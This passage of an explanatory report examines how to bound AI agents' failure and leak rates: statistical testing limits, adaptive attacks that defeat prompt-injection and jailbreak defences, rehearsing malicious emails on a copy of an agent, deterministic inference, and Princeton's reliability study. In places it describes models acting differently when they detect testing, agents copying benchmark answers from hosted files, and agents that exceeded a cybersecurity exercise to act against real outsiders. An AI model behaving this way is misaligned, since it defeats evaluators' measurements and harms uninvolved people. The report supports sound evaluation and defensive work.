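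Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that few people start out so ignorant, so they also tried a more informed prior. In their example, the system must have a 50% chance of surviving a million hours, and it has run for only 1,000 hours in testing, without failure. To reach 50% after the test, the assessor had to start with a 46% chance before it, so nearly all of the final confidence came from the prior.

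### Independent tests, realistic inputs and an unchanged system

A test series can contain less evidence than its length suggests. If evaluators test an agent on 30 documents ten times each, and the outcome depends mainly on the document, the evidence is closer to that of 30 tests than 300, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to 9.5%. The repetitions are still useful for measuring how consistently the agent treats a given document.

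Failures also come in clusters. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) mention that one failure can damage software's internal state and make the next more likely, and that a vehicle can meet a stretch of difficult conditions. An agent with a memory could similarly carry a mistake from one client's file into the next. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), ignoring even slight correlation can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. Salako and Zhao also found situations in which a perfect record justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures. This is possible because a tester would also see a perfect record if outcomes came in long streaks and the bad streak had not yet begun.

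The 3/*n* rule also requires test inputs to be drawn in the same way as inputs in use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. If an agent has processed a million invoices safely, that doesn't establish how often it would leak medical records. Even when the test documents are identical to those in use, a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

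Finally, the system has to stay the same. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence may no longer be valid after someone changes the model, a prompt, a tool or a workflow, and that the affected parts then need new tests. Suppliers replace their language models every few months, and an organisation can hardly run 11 million tests each time. Repairs also restart the count. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a fault worse than the old one, and that the only way to gain confidence in the fix seems to be another long period without failure.

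### Attackers choose the inputs

Suppose one email in ten million would make the agent leak a document. If the agent received 10,000 emails a day and such emails arrived only by chance, the organisation would wait almost three years on average for the first. An attacker who discovers one can send it immediately and repeatedly. More random tests would improve the estimate of the leak rate on ordinary mail but would help little against someone searching for the exceptions.

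*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how much worse a defence can do against attacks adapted to it than against a fixed set of attacks. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, re-examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to make a model break its rules. In the original tests, which typically used a fixed collection of known attacks, almost no attacks succeeded against most of the defences. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two prompt-injection defences that had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks let through over 95% of the adapted ones.

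Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, so their results show that these defences can fail, but not how little computing power a criminal would need to defeat them. Newer defences may be stronger, but testing them against a fixed collection of old attacks can't establish that. Surviving one adaptive attacker doesn't bound the success rate of later attackers either, because the next may search better. In attack tests, 3/*n* limits only the success rate of attacks drawn from the same source as the ones tested.

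### Forecasting rare behaviours from small samples

Counting passes and failures discards information, because an agent that nearly leaked scores the same pass as one that was never close. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead measure the probability that a given query leads to the unwanted behaviour, even when that probability is tiny. When the behaviour is producing a specific piece of text, they can calculate the probability directly from the model's token probabilities, without waiting for the text to appear.

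Jones and colleagues then look at how the highest leak probability rises as the number of queries grows. Suppose the riskiest of 100 documents has a leak probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it shrinks by a third again with every further tenfold increase. For 10,000 documents the exponent is then about 2.7, a leak probability of one in 460, and for 100,000 it is about 1.8, or one in 60. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten riskiest queries in the sample. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate flood risk, gives reason to expect this pattern for many distributions, though not for all.

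In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts based on 900 queries predicted the highest risk among 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Over a wider range of settings the figure was 72%, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. Forecasts this accurate are useful for deciding whether a problem deserves attention, but an organisation that needs a firm bound would have to add a generous margin.

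The method assumes that future queries come from the same source as the sample, and Jones and colleagues did not test it against attackers who adapt. It also assumes that the trend continues. If the sample lacks a rare type of document that triggers leaks for a different reason, the trend will not reflect those leaks. Their experiments also concerned single answers. An agent can leak through many different sequences of actions, so evaluators would usually have to estimate the probability of a leak by running the agent repeatedly on each document.

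*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a more efficient way to estimate the risk of each query. It reports that forecasts based on 30% of a set of 7,725 queries were reliable when checked against the other 70%. This is a much easier test than extrapolating from 900 to 90,000, because the forecasts cover little more than twice as many queries as the sample, and all 7,725 are rewordings of 309 queries.

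### Starting with other evidence

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have analysed its code, or seen similar systems at work for years. It is hard to turn this knowledge into a prior without inventing details. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Salako and Zhao describe and extend, requires only a few statements from the assessor, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than ε", where ε is a strict engineering goal. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those statements gives the least favourable conclusion.

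For a clean series of *n* independent tests, it is easy to see what that prior looks like. Let *b* be the highest acceptable failure rate and θ the assessor's initial confidence that the goal ε has been met. In the worst case, a good system is only just good enough, with a rate of exactly ε, and a bad one is only just too bad, with a rate barely above *b*, which makes it as hard as possible to catch. The confidence that the rate is acceptable is then

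θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ].

Suppose that, for the document agent, *b* is one leak a year and ε is one leak in ten years. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the agent meets ε needs about 3 million clean tests, instead of 11 million, to reach 95% confidence that it meets *b*. With 50% initial confidence, the assessor needs about 12 million, so the prior evidence does not reduce the number of tests needed. With 10%, the number is 21 million.

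The saving therefore depends on a justified belief, before any testing, that the agent is very probably excellent. A good record with similar products doesn't easily justify that belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an assessor who knows nothing else should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or 86% after five successes. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for a newly trained model. A proof that the harness blocks most routes for a leak would better justify high initial confidence.

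The quality of the records also matters. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study logs that record when a vehicle's safety monitor failed but not whether it braked needlessly or missed a danger. They found that such logs can support dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. An agent's log that lists "four errors" has the same defect if it doesn't show which were needless refusals and which were leaks.

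### Stress tests

Littlewood and Strigini explain why passing a stress test is weak evidence that software will work in ordinary use. Engineers who can't wait to see whether a bridge fails can overload it and, if it holds, infer that it will hold under ordinary traffic. Software fails because of particular, non-obvious combinations of events, not because some measurable strain becomes too great. They regard stress testing mainly as a way to find bugs. Pan and colleagues are more hopeful about accelerated tests for AI, in which testers reword queries, inject errors or supply hostile inputs, but they accept that "stress" must be redefined for AI.

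Stress tests can put a bound on the overall failure rate if testers know how common the difficult cases are. Suppose every leak comes from documents that mix two clients' affairs, and one document in 1,000 does this. About 11,000 tests on mixed documents without a leak would then support the same bound as 11 million on ordinary ones. Importance sampling, which Salako and Muhammad list among the methods for testing self-driving cars, generalises this idea by testing rare dangerous situations more often and correcting for their true frequency. But the bound can be wrong if leaks also come from a kind of document that nobody thought of, or if an attacker makes mixed documents more common.

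Testers can also search for inputs that cause failure. Jones and colleagues note that the search may find failures too rare to matter in practice, or miss important ones because the testers looked in the wrong place. Any failure found is real and worth fixing, but there is no agreed way to convert an unsuccessful search into a failure rate.

### Asking less of the software

Regulators in other industries have responded to these limits partly by not relying on test counts. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, and lets manufacturers use disciplined development methods to reduce errors instead. It also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, whatever the failure's calculated probability. Littlewood and Strigini describe a British nuclear power guideline that barred safety analyses from assuming that critical software fails less often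 than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed a lower risk had to add separate safety mechanisms.

About 30,000 representative tests without a failure would support a claimed failure rate of one in 10,000 for the document agent. At its workload, that rate still allows one leak a day, so the organisation would need safeguards outside the model to stop nearly all the leaks.

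## Removing randomness from language-model inference

An agent's owner might try to make it easier to test by removing randomness from inference, the computation by which a trained model produces its output. But commercial services give different answers to the same request even at temperature 0, the setting at which the software always picks the most likely token instead of drawing each one at random.

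In September 2025, Horace He investigated why language models can give different responses to the same prompt at temperature 0, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large model whose weights anyone can download, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

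### Why a busy server changes the answer

The differences begin with rounding, which also leaves gaps in proofs about neural networks. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because rounding removes each 4, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. A model computes its score for each possible next token through many such sums. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, the order of the additions can determine which one scores higher.

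Parallel timing rarely explains the changing order, although many engineers blamed it. A graphics processor (GPU) divides a sum among many cores. In some GPU routines, or kernels, each core adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order depends on which cores finish first. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the kernels that run a language model almost never work this way. When the lab multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times, the results were identical to the last bit. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) tested a range of models and found real timing effects only in certain kernels that unpack weights stored as integers.

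The main cause of randomness is batching. A server processes several users' requests together to make full use of the GPU, and kernels divide the work differently depending on the batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. If the row is alone, the kernel splits it between two processing units to keep both busy, and computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). If there are four rows, each unit takes whole rows and adds the numbers from left to right. If each sum is rounded to three significant digits, the row 1,000, 0, 4, 4 adds up to 1,010 when it is alone and to 1,000 in the larger batch.

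The same request can therefore get different answers at quiet and busy times. The server itself is deterministic, since the same requests in the same batches always give the same results. But each user controls only one request, and the server's load depends on other users, so its answers are non-deterministic from that user's point of view. In Cankaya's experiments, the number of neighbouring requests affected an answer, but their wording did not.

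One changed token can alter everything after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two outputs for a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but most pairs diverged almost completely after the first difference. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a model 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of load. The wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, but the share of correct answers stayed at about 94% throughout, so the overall score did not reveal these changes.

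### The repair and its price

Thinking Machines Lab wrote *batch-invariant* kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. For example, one step in a language model combines information from all the earlier tokens. An ordinary kernel might split 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250, or into some other number of pieces, depending on how much work the GPU has. The new kernel always splits them into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, a batch of 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after some optimization.

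Users can keep random sampling and still get this repeatability. Software draws its "random" numbers from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same draws. SGLang, one of the two main open-source programs for serving language models, has a mode that combines a seed for each request with batch-invariant kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported that this mode was 34% slower on average and recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The other program, vLLM, has a similar mode, which its documentation page *Batch Invariance* still labels as beta. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built such kernels into both training and inference for its V4 models, with "minimal performance overhead" according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

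Measurements from 2026 show that the slowdown from deterministic inference depends heavily on the method. Zhao and colleagues found that vLLM's deterministic mode cut the output of large models by up to 74%. In an experiment by Gond and colleagues, SGLang produced 931 tokens a second for 11 ordinary requests, but only 415 when one of them needed a deterministic answer, because all 11 then had to use the slower kernels. Newer methods keep the fast kernels, so speed is becoming a weak reason to reject determinism. Zhao and colleagues pad every batch to a constant size with dummy entries while the model is writing its answers, which keeps the kernels from changing the order of their calculations. Xin and colleagues fix only the few settings through which the batch influences the choice of kernel. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard software, compared with 1.67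 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes.

A bigger problem is that deterministic modes do not work on every model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared models' raw scores bit by bit while varying the batch, how the server split long prompts, and its reuse of earlier work. On a Llama model, vLLM's deterministic mode passed every test. On Gemma 3, which is not on vLLM's list of tested models, every built-in mode they tried failed some tests of each kind. In one configuration, 103 of 296 comparisons failed when only the batch changed. Different scores do not always change the output text, but identical text is no longer guaranteed.

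Qin and colleagues built an inference program, Vosti, with a machine-checked proof of determinism. Determinism here means that any two runs with the same model, setup, prompt and starting seed produce bit-identical scores and the same tokens until the shorter run ends. Like noninterference, this property is defined by comparing runs, and it rules out other people's requests affecting the result. The proof covers a single GPU and assumes that the compiler and hardware work correctly.

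### Why deterministic does not mean predictable

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that an inference program that always returned the same meaningless token would also meet this definition. Determinism requires only that the output recur, whatever it is.

If the law firm runs its email agent on Vosti with a fixed seed, the agent will write the same email whenever the request, the inbox, the folder and every reply from a tool are the same. In daily use they never are, because the harness inserts today's date, a new message arrives, or the mail server reports a different delivery time. In the Feynman experiment, differences in the last digits of some sums were enough to change what the model wrote, and a changed word usually moves the scores much more than that. The agent might offer the other side a meeting on Friday when it runs on 3 December, but first open the takeover memo and then mention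 it when given the same request on 4 December, even though each run could be repeated exactly with its own inputs.

The only known general way to find out what a large model will do with a given input is to run it. The firm can run the agent in advance on any input it thinks of, but there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. A deterministic process can still be unpredictable. Cryptographic hash functions, which websites use to protect stored passwords, always turn the same password into the same string of characters, but nobody can foresee the string without doing the computation. Language models are much more regular, and two emails that differ only in the date will mostly get similar replies. But the firm has to establish this regularity by testing or analysis, because determinism doesn't guarantee it.

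Determinism doesn't lower the failure rate either. Suppose an agent that samples at random has a 1% chance of leaking each of 10,000 documents. If the firm assigns each document a fixed seed, each one will leak either every time or never, and about 100 will leak. In the mathematics test, Xin and colleagues' deterministic system still got about 6% of the problems wrong. Repeating a test on the same input also no longer adds any evidence.

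### Replay, regression tests and checks on the provider

Determinism is more useful after something has gone wrong. If the agent sends out a confidential passage, an investigator can replay the run and change one thing at a time, such as removing the suspicious email from a stranger to see whether the agent still attaches the file. Any difference must come from the change, not from chance. The same method can expose a violation of noninterference, for example if removing the takeover memo changes the day the agent proposes.

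To replay a run, the firm needs the seed, the exact model and a record of everything the model read, including the tools' replies, because rerunning the model doesn't restore the inbox to its earlier state. The supplier may have withdrawn the model by then. Cankaya got bit-identical results from ordinary software, without batch-invariant kernels, when the type of GPU, the weights, the software versions, the division of work among GPUs and the batch size at each step were all the same. The exceptions were the few kernels that depend on timing. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. In a test on one block of a small model, all 71 million intermediate values matched, so an investigator may not need the same hardware.

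Developers can use determinism in regression tests, which check that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. If they replace a tool and the agent's behaviour changes on a saved case, the new tool is responsible. Someone still has to judge whether the change matters, since even a harmless edit to a prompt will reword many replies. Developers should also test with several seeds, because some failures may appear only under certain seeds.

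Customers can also check whether a provider ran the model it advertised. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which some companies' versions of the model Kimi K2 matched a reference version's tool use only 61% to 72% of the time. It also cites a bug at Anthropic that put Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English prompts and went unnoticed for weeks. If inference is deterministic, the checker reruns a request once and checks that the output is identical. Otherwise, the check is statistical. Karvonen and colleagues rerun the model with the provider's seed, which reproduces over 98% of the tokens, and measure how far the rest deviate. With 300 tokens of output, they could detect almost perfectly whether a provider had substituted a cheaper version with heavily rounded weights.

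A checker can rerun a random sample of records instead of all of them. If a provider falsifies one record in 1,000, rerunning 3,200 has a 96% chance of catching at least one falsified record, by the same arithmetic as the 3/*n* rule. But the checker needs a copy of the model, which customers of closed models don't have. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents an audit that relies only on the returned text, and notes that the methods with strong guarantees need the provider's cooperation. Even a perfect check establishes only which model ran, so it can't rule out that the model will leak a secret.

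### Rehearsed attacks

Determinism can also help an attacker. Suppose the firm's agent uses a public model at temperature 0 and a harness that anyone can download. An attacker can set up a copy and test thousands of malicious emails on it without the defenders seeing the failures. If the attacker can reproduce everything the real agent will read, an email that works on the copy will also work on the firm's agent, and will work again whenever the same situation recurs. If the agent sampled at random, the same email might need many attempts, all of them visible to the defenders.

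The attacker will rarely know the whole contents of a private inbox, so most rehearsals of an attack will be inexact. The firm can make them less exact by sampling with a new secret seed for each request, and keeping a protected log of the seeds so it can still replay a run. This defence doesn't work at temperature 0, where sampling doesn't depend on a seed. It is also weak at higher temperatures, because an attacker can search for wording that succeeds under almost any seed.

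## Running the same task many times: Princeton's reliability study

Without deterministic inference, an agent that completes a task today may fail at it tomorrow. A benchmark that reports the success rate from a single run of each task doesn't show this. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran each task repeatedly, varied its wording and environment, and asked the agents how confident they were. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, and summarised the results in twelve metrics, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They concluded that over about 24 months of releases, the models had become far more accurate but only slightly more reliable.

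### The tasks and the procedure

One of the study's two benchmarks, τ-bench ("tau-bench"), imitates customer service. Yao, Shinn and colleagues published it in 2024. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to move to an earlier flight. The agent talks to the customer, looks up and changes records in a database, and must follow company rules on matters such as refunds. A program then checks whether the database is in the correct state. The original has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the airline tasks because other researchers had found faults in the other 24. Some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights although the rules forbade it, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page on τ-bench.

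The other benchmark, GAIA, consists of questions that most people can answer by searching the web, reading files and doing some arithmetic. The study used 165 of them, and a program compared each answer with the correct one.

The group ran each task five times and set the temperature to 0 where the supplier allowed it. At that setting, rounding and server load are the main sources of variation within the model. Some of the variation on τ-bench may also come from the simulated customer, which is itself a language model.

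They also repeated the tasks under three kinds of disturbance. For the first, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrote each instruction in five ways that imitate hurried typing, with abbreviations and typos. For the second, they changed formats and names, so that a tool might return "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". For the third, they simulated faults such as timeouts in 20% of tool calls. After finishing a task, the agent reviewed the record of its run and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also searched the records for broken rules.

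### Consistency and pass^k

If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its *outcome consistency* on that task is (2*p* − 1)². Five successes in five runs give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. The scale is symmetrical, so one success in five also gives 0.36 and none gives 1. The agent's overall score is the average across tasks.

An earlier version of the paper used a formula that gave an outcome consistency score of 0 to every task with mixed results, even one with four successes in five runs. Older figures for outcome consistency are therefore too low. Readers noticed the mistake, and Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, explains the correction. The new formula gives scores that are slightly too high when there are few runs. An agent that succeeded at random half the time on every task should score 0, but with five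 runs it would score 0.2 on average.

τ-bench introduced a different measure, pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, this is *p*ᵏ. At *p* = 0.8 and *k* = 8 it is about 17%. The similarly named pass@k is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, which in this example exceeds 99.999%. A developer who can discard bad attempts may care about pass@k, while an airline that serves each customer once needs a high pass^k. An attacker who needs only one success benefits from pass@k.

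A benchmark's pass^k is the average of *p*ᵏ over its tasks, so it depends on how failures are distributed across them. Suppose one agent has an 80% chance of succeeding on each task, and another always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Both have 80% accuracy, but over eight attempts pass^k is 17% for the first agent and 80% for the second. Their outcome consistency scores are 0.36 and 1, respectively. The second agent is much easier to use safely, because its owner can find the tasks it fails and give them to someone else. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) cites τ-bench results in which agents that succeeded on 60% of first attempts were consistent over several trials only 25% of the time.

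Rabanser and colleagues also measure whether an agent takes the same actions in the same order each time. Suppose the law firm's email agent opens the inbox, then the calendar, and sends a reply. On the next run it opens the calendar before the inbox, then sends the reply. The mix of actions is identical, so its *distributional* consistency is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two changes in three steps, so its *sequential* consistency is only about 0.33. Across the models, agents chose similar actions from run to run but varied their order more.

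The sequence score penalises harmless and harmful differences in order equally. The difference here is harmless, but an airline agent that opens a customer's account before verifying the customer's identity has broken a security rule, even if the booking ends up correct. Rabanser and colleagues accept that variety can be useful, for instance when an agent has to work around an obstacle, and let users leave the path metrics out of the average. For a security review, a rule about the order of particular steps is more informative than a general similarity score.

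The last consistency metric compares the resources each run uses, such as time and money. Agents' resource use varied widely on GAIA, which makes costs hard to forecast.

### Robustness

Each robustness score is the agent's accuracy under a disturbance divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 60% when users reword their requests scores 0.75.

Most models scored close to 1 for tool faults and changed formats. Rewording caused more trouble, with scores ranging from 0.66 to 1.00 according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but struggle with paraphrases. This may be partly because the simulated faults were mild. In the published procedure, the software retries each faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of success.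 All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so the agent faces a failure in about 2% of its tool calls.

Rewording also matters more when the task is open-ended. A misread phrase on τ-bench still leaves only a few sensible tool calls, while on GAIA it can lead to an entirely different web search. An agent that reads a law firm's correspondence resembles the GAIA agents in this respect, because people phrase the same request in many different ways.

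### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

The study measures predictability by how well an agent's reported confidence matches its results, not by whether its behavior is bounded or its failure rate is known. An agent that leaked files could still score perfectly if it reported 0% confidence each time.

*Calibration* measures whether an agent's confidence matches its success rate. An agent should complete about 80% of the tasks on which it reports 80% confidence. The study sorts tasks into ten ranges of confidence, averages the gap between confidence and success rate, and subtracts the result from 1.

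*Discrimination* measures how well an agent's confidence ratings separate its successes from its failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An agent that gives every task the same rating therefore scores 0.5, as does one that guesses its ratings.

The *Brier score* combines both qualities. If *c* is the stated confidence as a fraction and *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the study's version is 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)². An agent maximises its expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. The following example shows three agents that each succeed on eight tasks out of ten:

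| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% every time | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 99% every time | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 95% on successes, 30% on failures | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The agent that always reports 80% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help its owner decide which results to check. The agent in the last row is slightly less well calibrated but far more useful, because its owner can catch both failures by reviewing every result with confidence below 50%.

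Calibration clearly improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. So the confidence models report increasingly matches their accuracy on average, but users still can't use it to identify which particular answers are wrong.

The Brier-based score, the study's overall measure of predictability, also rises with accuracy. An agent that always reports its average success rate as its confidence scores 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.91 if it succeeds 90% of the time, even though its reports don't show which tasks it will fail. Princeton University's page *GPT-5.5* gives the OpenAI model a score of 0.844 on τ-bench, with 79.5% accuracy. It would have scored nearly as high, 0.837, by reporting 79.5% confidence on every task.

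The confidence ratings are also limited as a security measure because the agents gave them after finishing the task, when a refund had already gone out or an email had been sent. A rating could prevent harm only if the harness held back irreversible actions until the agent had given it. The agent would also have to report its confidence honestly, and an attacker who had taken it over through prompt injection could tell it to report 100%.

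### Why safety stays out of the average

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier-based score. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because rare disasters barely change an average. If safety were a fourth component, a catastrophic act in 1% of runs would lower the overall score by only 0.0025. They recommend treating any decline in safety as a hard constraint.

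Their safety score has a similar weakness. They multiply the share of runs with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. Each violation's severity counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so an agent that does something disastrous in 1% of runs gets the same score, 0.99, as one that makes a trivial mistake in 4%. GPT-5.5 scored 0.962 on τ-bench, although the judge found violations in 6.4% of its runs, about one conversation in 16. Their average severity was 0.6, so at least one received the highest weight. The most common violation across all the models was a wrong charge or refund.

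τ-bench needs a separate safety check because its test for success covers only the database. An agent that changes a flight correctly but tells the customer about another passenger's booking still passes. The language model judge has to detect the disclosure in the conversation, and the study acknowledges that using such a judge raises reliability concerns of its own.

The severity scale also suits customer service better than confidential work. Under the judge's instructions, exposure of personal data is "high" severity and gets 6 to 8 points out of 10. The study then converts points into weights, and any score above 5.5 and up to 8 becomes "medium", with a weight of 0.5. A law firm would probably give a leak of client data the highest weight, but it would need the individual judgements to recalculate the score.

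### How much reliability improved

Across both benchmarks, the 15 agents' accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The dashboard's pages on two other models, Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* and Princeton University's *GPT-5.2*, allow a comparison with GPT-5.5 on τ-bench:

| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | March 2024 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
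| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.000 | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Brier-based score | 0.380 | 0.695 | 0.844 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Runs without a detected violation | 35.9% | 94.9% | 93.6% |

These figures are consistent with three runs of each of the 26 tasks, although the paper describes five. If there were three, Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on seven tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and GPT-5.5 on five. Accuracy almost quadrupled across these models, but the number of tasks with mixed results hardly changed. GPT-5.5 succeeded all three times on 18 or 19 tasks, about 70% of the total. If its chance of success were 79.5% on every task, that share would be only about 50%, so its failures are concentrated in a few tasks. With so few tasks and runs, small differences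 between models mean little. For example, GPT-5.5 has a slightly lower share of clean runs than GPT-5.2 because of one more violation.

The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how the study combines its metrics. Robustness makes up a third of the total, but it was already high for weak models and has little room to rise. Weak models also earn points for failing consistently. The shortfall from a perfect score is 0.31 for the least reliable agent and 0.13 for the most reliable, less than half as large. The individual metrics support the finding more firmly, particularly outcome consistency and, on GAIA, discrimination. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and doesn't always use the same one.

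The dashboard's last major update added GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All were noticeably more accurate than earlier models. Reliability again rose a little on τ-bench, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. The newest of these models dates from May 2026, so the study has no results for the models released in the second half of the year.

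### What a good score leaves open

An agent that always fails has perfect outcome consistency. Claude 3 Haiku came close on GAIA, where it answered 12.9% of the questions correctly and scored 0.84 for consistency. No other agent scored higher. GPT-5.5 answered 62.8% correctly and scored 0.60. Rabanser and colleagues intended the metric to be separate from capability, and constant failure can be the safer behaviour if the agent merely refuses. But a buyer who looks at consistency without checking accuracy could choose a useless agent.

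Some object that better models will make separate reliability tests unnecessary, because a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. Their answer holds as long as accuracy stays well below 100%. At 99.99%, five runs per task would reveal almost nothing about the remaining failures, and evaluators would need far more runs to put a bound on how often they occur.

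Agents can also score well on a benchmark by looking up the answers instead of solving the tasks. While revising the study, the group found that agents could open a file containing the correct answer, see GAIA's name in file paths, and visit websites that hosted copies of its questions and answers. In many cases, agents had gone straight to such a site. An agent that copies its answers is accurate and consistent, but its scores don't carry over to tasks where it can't look up the answers. The group removed the answer file, took the benchmark's name out of the file paths, and blocked common sites that host the data.

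The study's most important limitation for security is that it deliberately excludes attackers. It measures how agents handle accidental faults and ordinary variation, such as rewordings by GPT-4o that aren't meant to deceive. Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security*, in which members of the group apply the study to security, emphasises that agents are unreliable even without adversaries. A poor score is therefore enough reason to withhold secrets from an agent, but a good score doesn't justify sharing them, because an attacker will look for inputs on which the agent fails.

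### Defining failure before measuring it

Reliability engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet transfer to agents, because there is no agreed meaning of failure, no fixed mix of tasks and no stable environment. They therefore propose measurements that researchers can make now and leave the formal framework for later.

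In their September 2026 review, Pan and colleagues put more weight on the definitions. They hold that a reliability claim is valid only if it specifies what counts as failure, under which conditions the system will operate, and what evidence supports the claim. They count a correct result as a failure if the agent reached it in an unacceptable way, such as by taking unauthorised actions, breaching privacy or using invalid reasoning. If an agent notices that it lacks support for a conclusion and asks a person for help, they count that as reliable, although a benchmark like GAIA would mark it wrong.

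A single organisation can settle these definitions more easily than the whole field can. The law firm can define failure as confidential material reaching someone without clearance. It can list the tools, the folders and the kinds of correspondence the agent will handle, including hostile messages. Then it can run the Princeton procedure on its own tasks, with its own harness and severity weights. The firm would learn which tasks the agent handles erratically and whether the agent's confidence ratings help it choose which drafts to review.

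Pan and colleagues expect agents to need restrictions even when their measurements are good. They suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but limiting its authority as if it were an untrusted service account (a login used by software). The limits should be permissions and independent checks that the agent cannot waive.

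## Agents that exceeded their task: the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 tests

An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a difficult cybersecurity exercise. Some of them acted against real people and organisations unconnected to the exercise, although nobody had tampered with their inputs or told them to deceive anyone.

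### What happened

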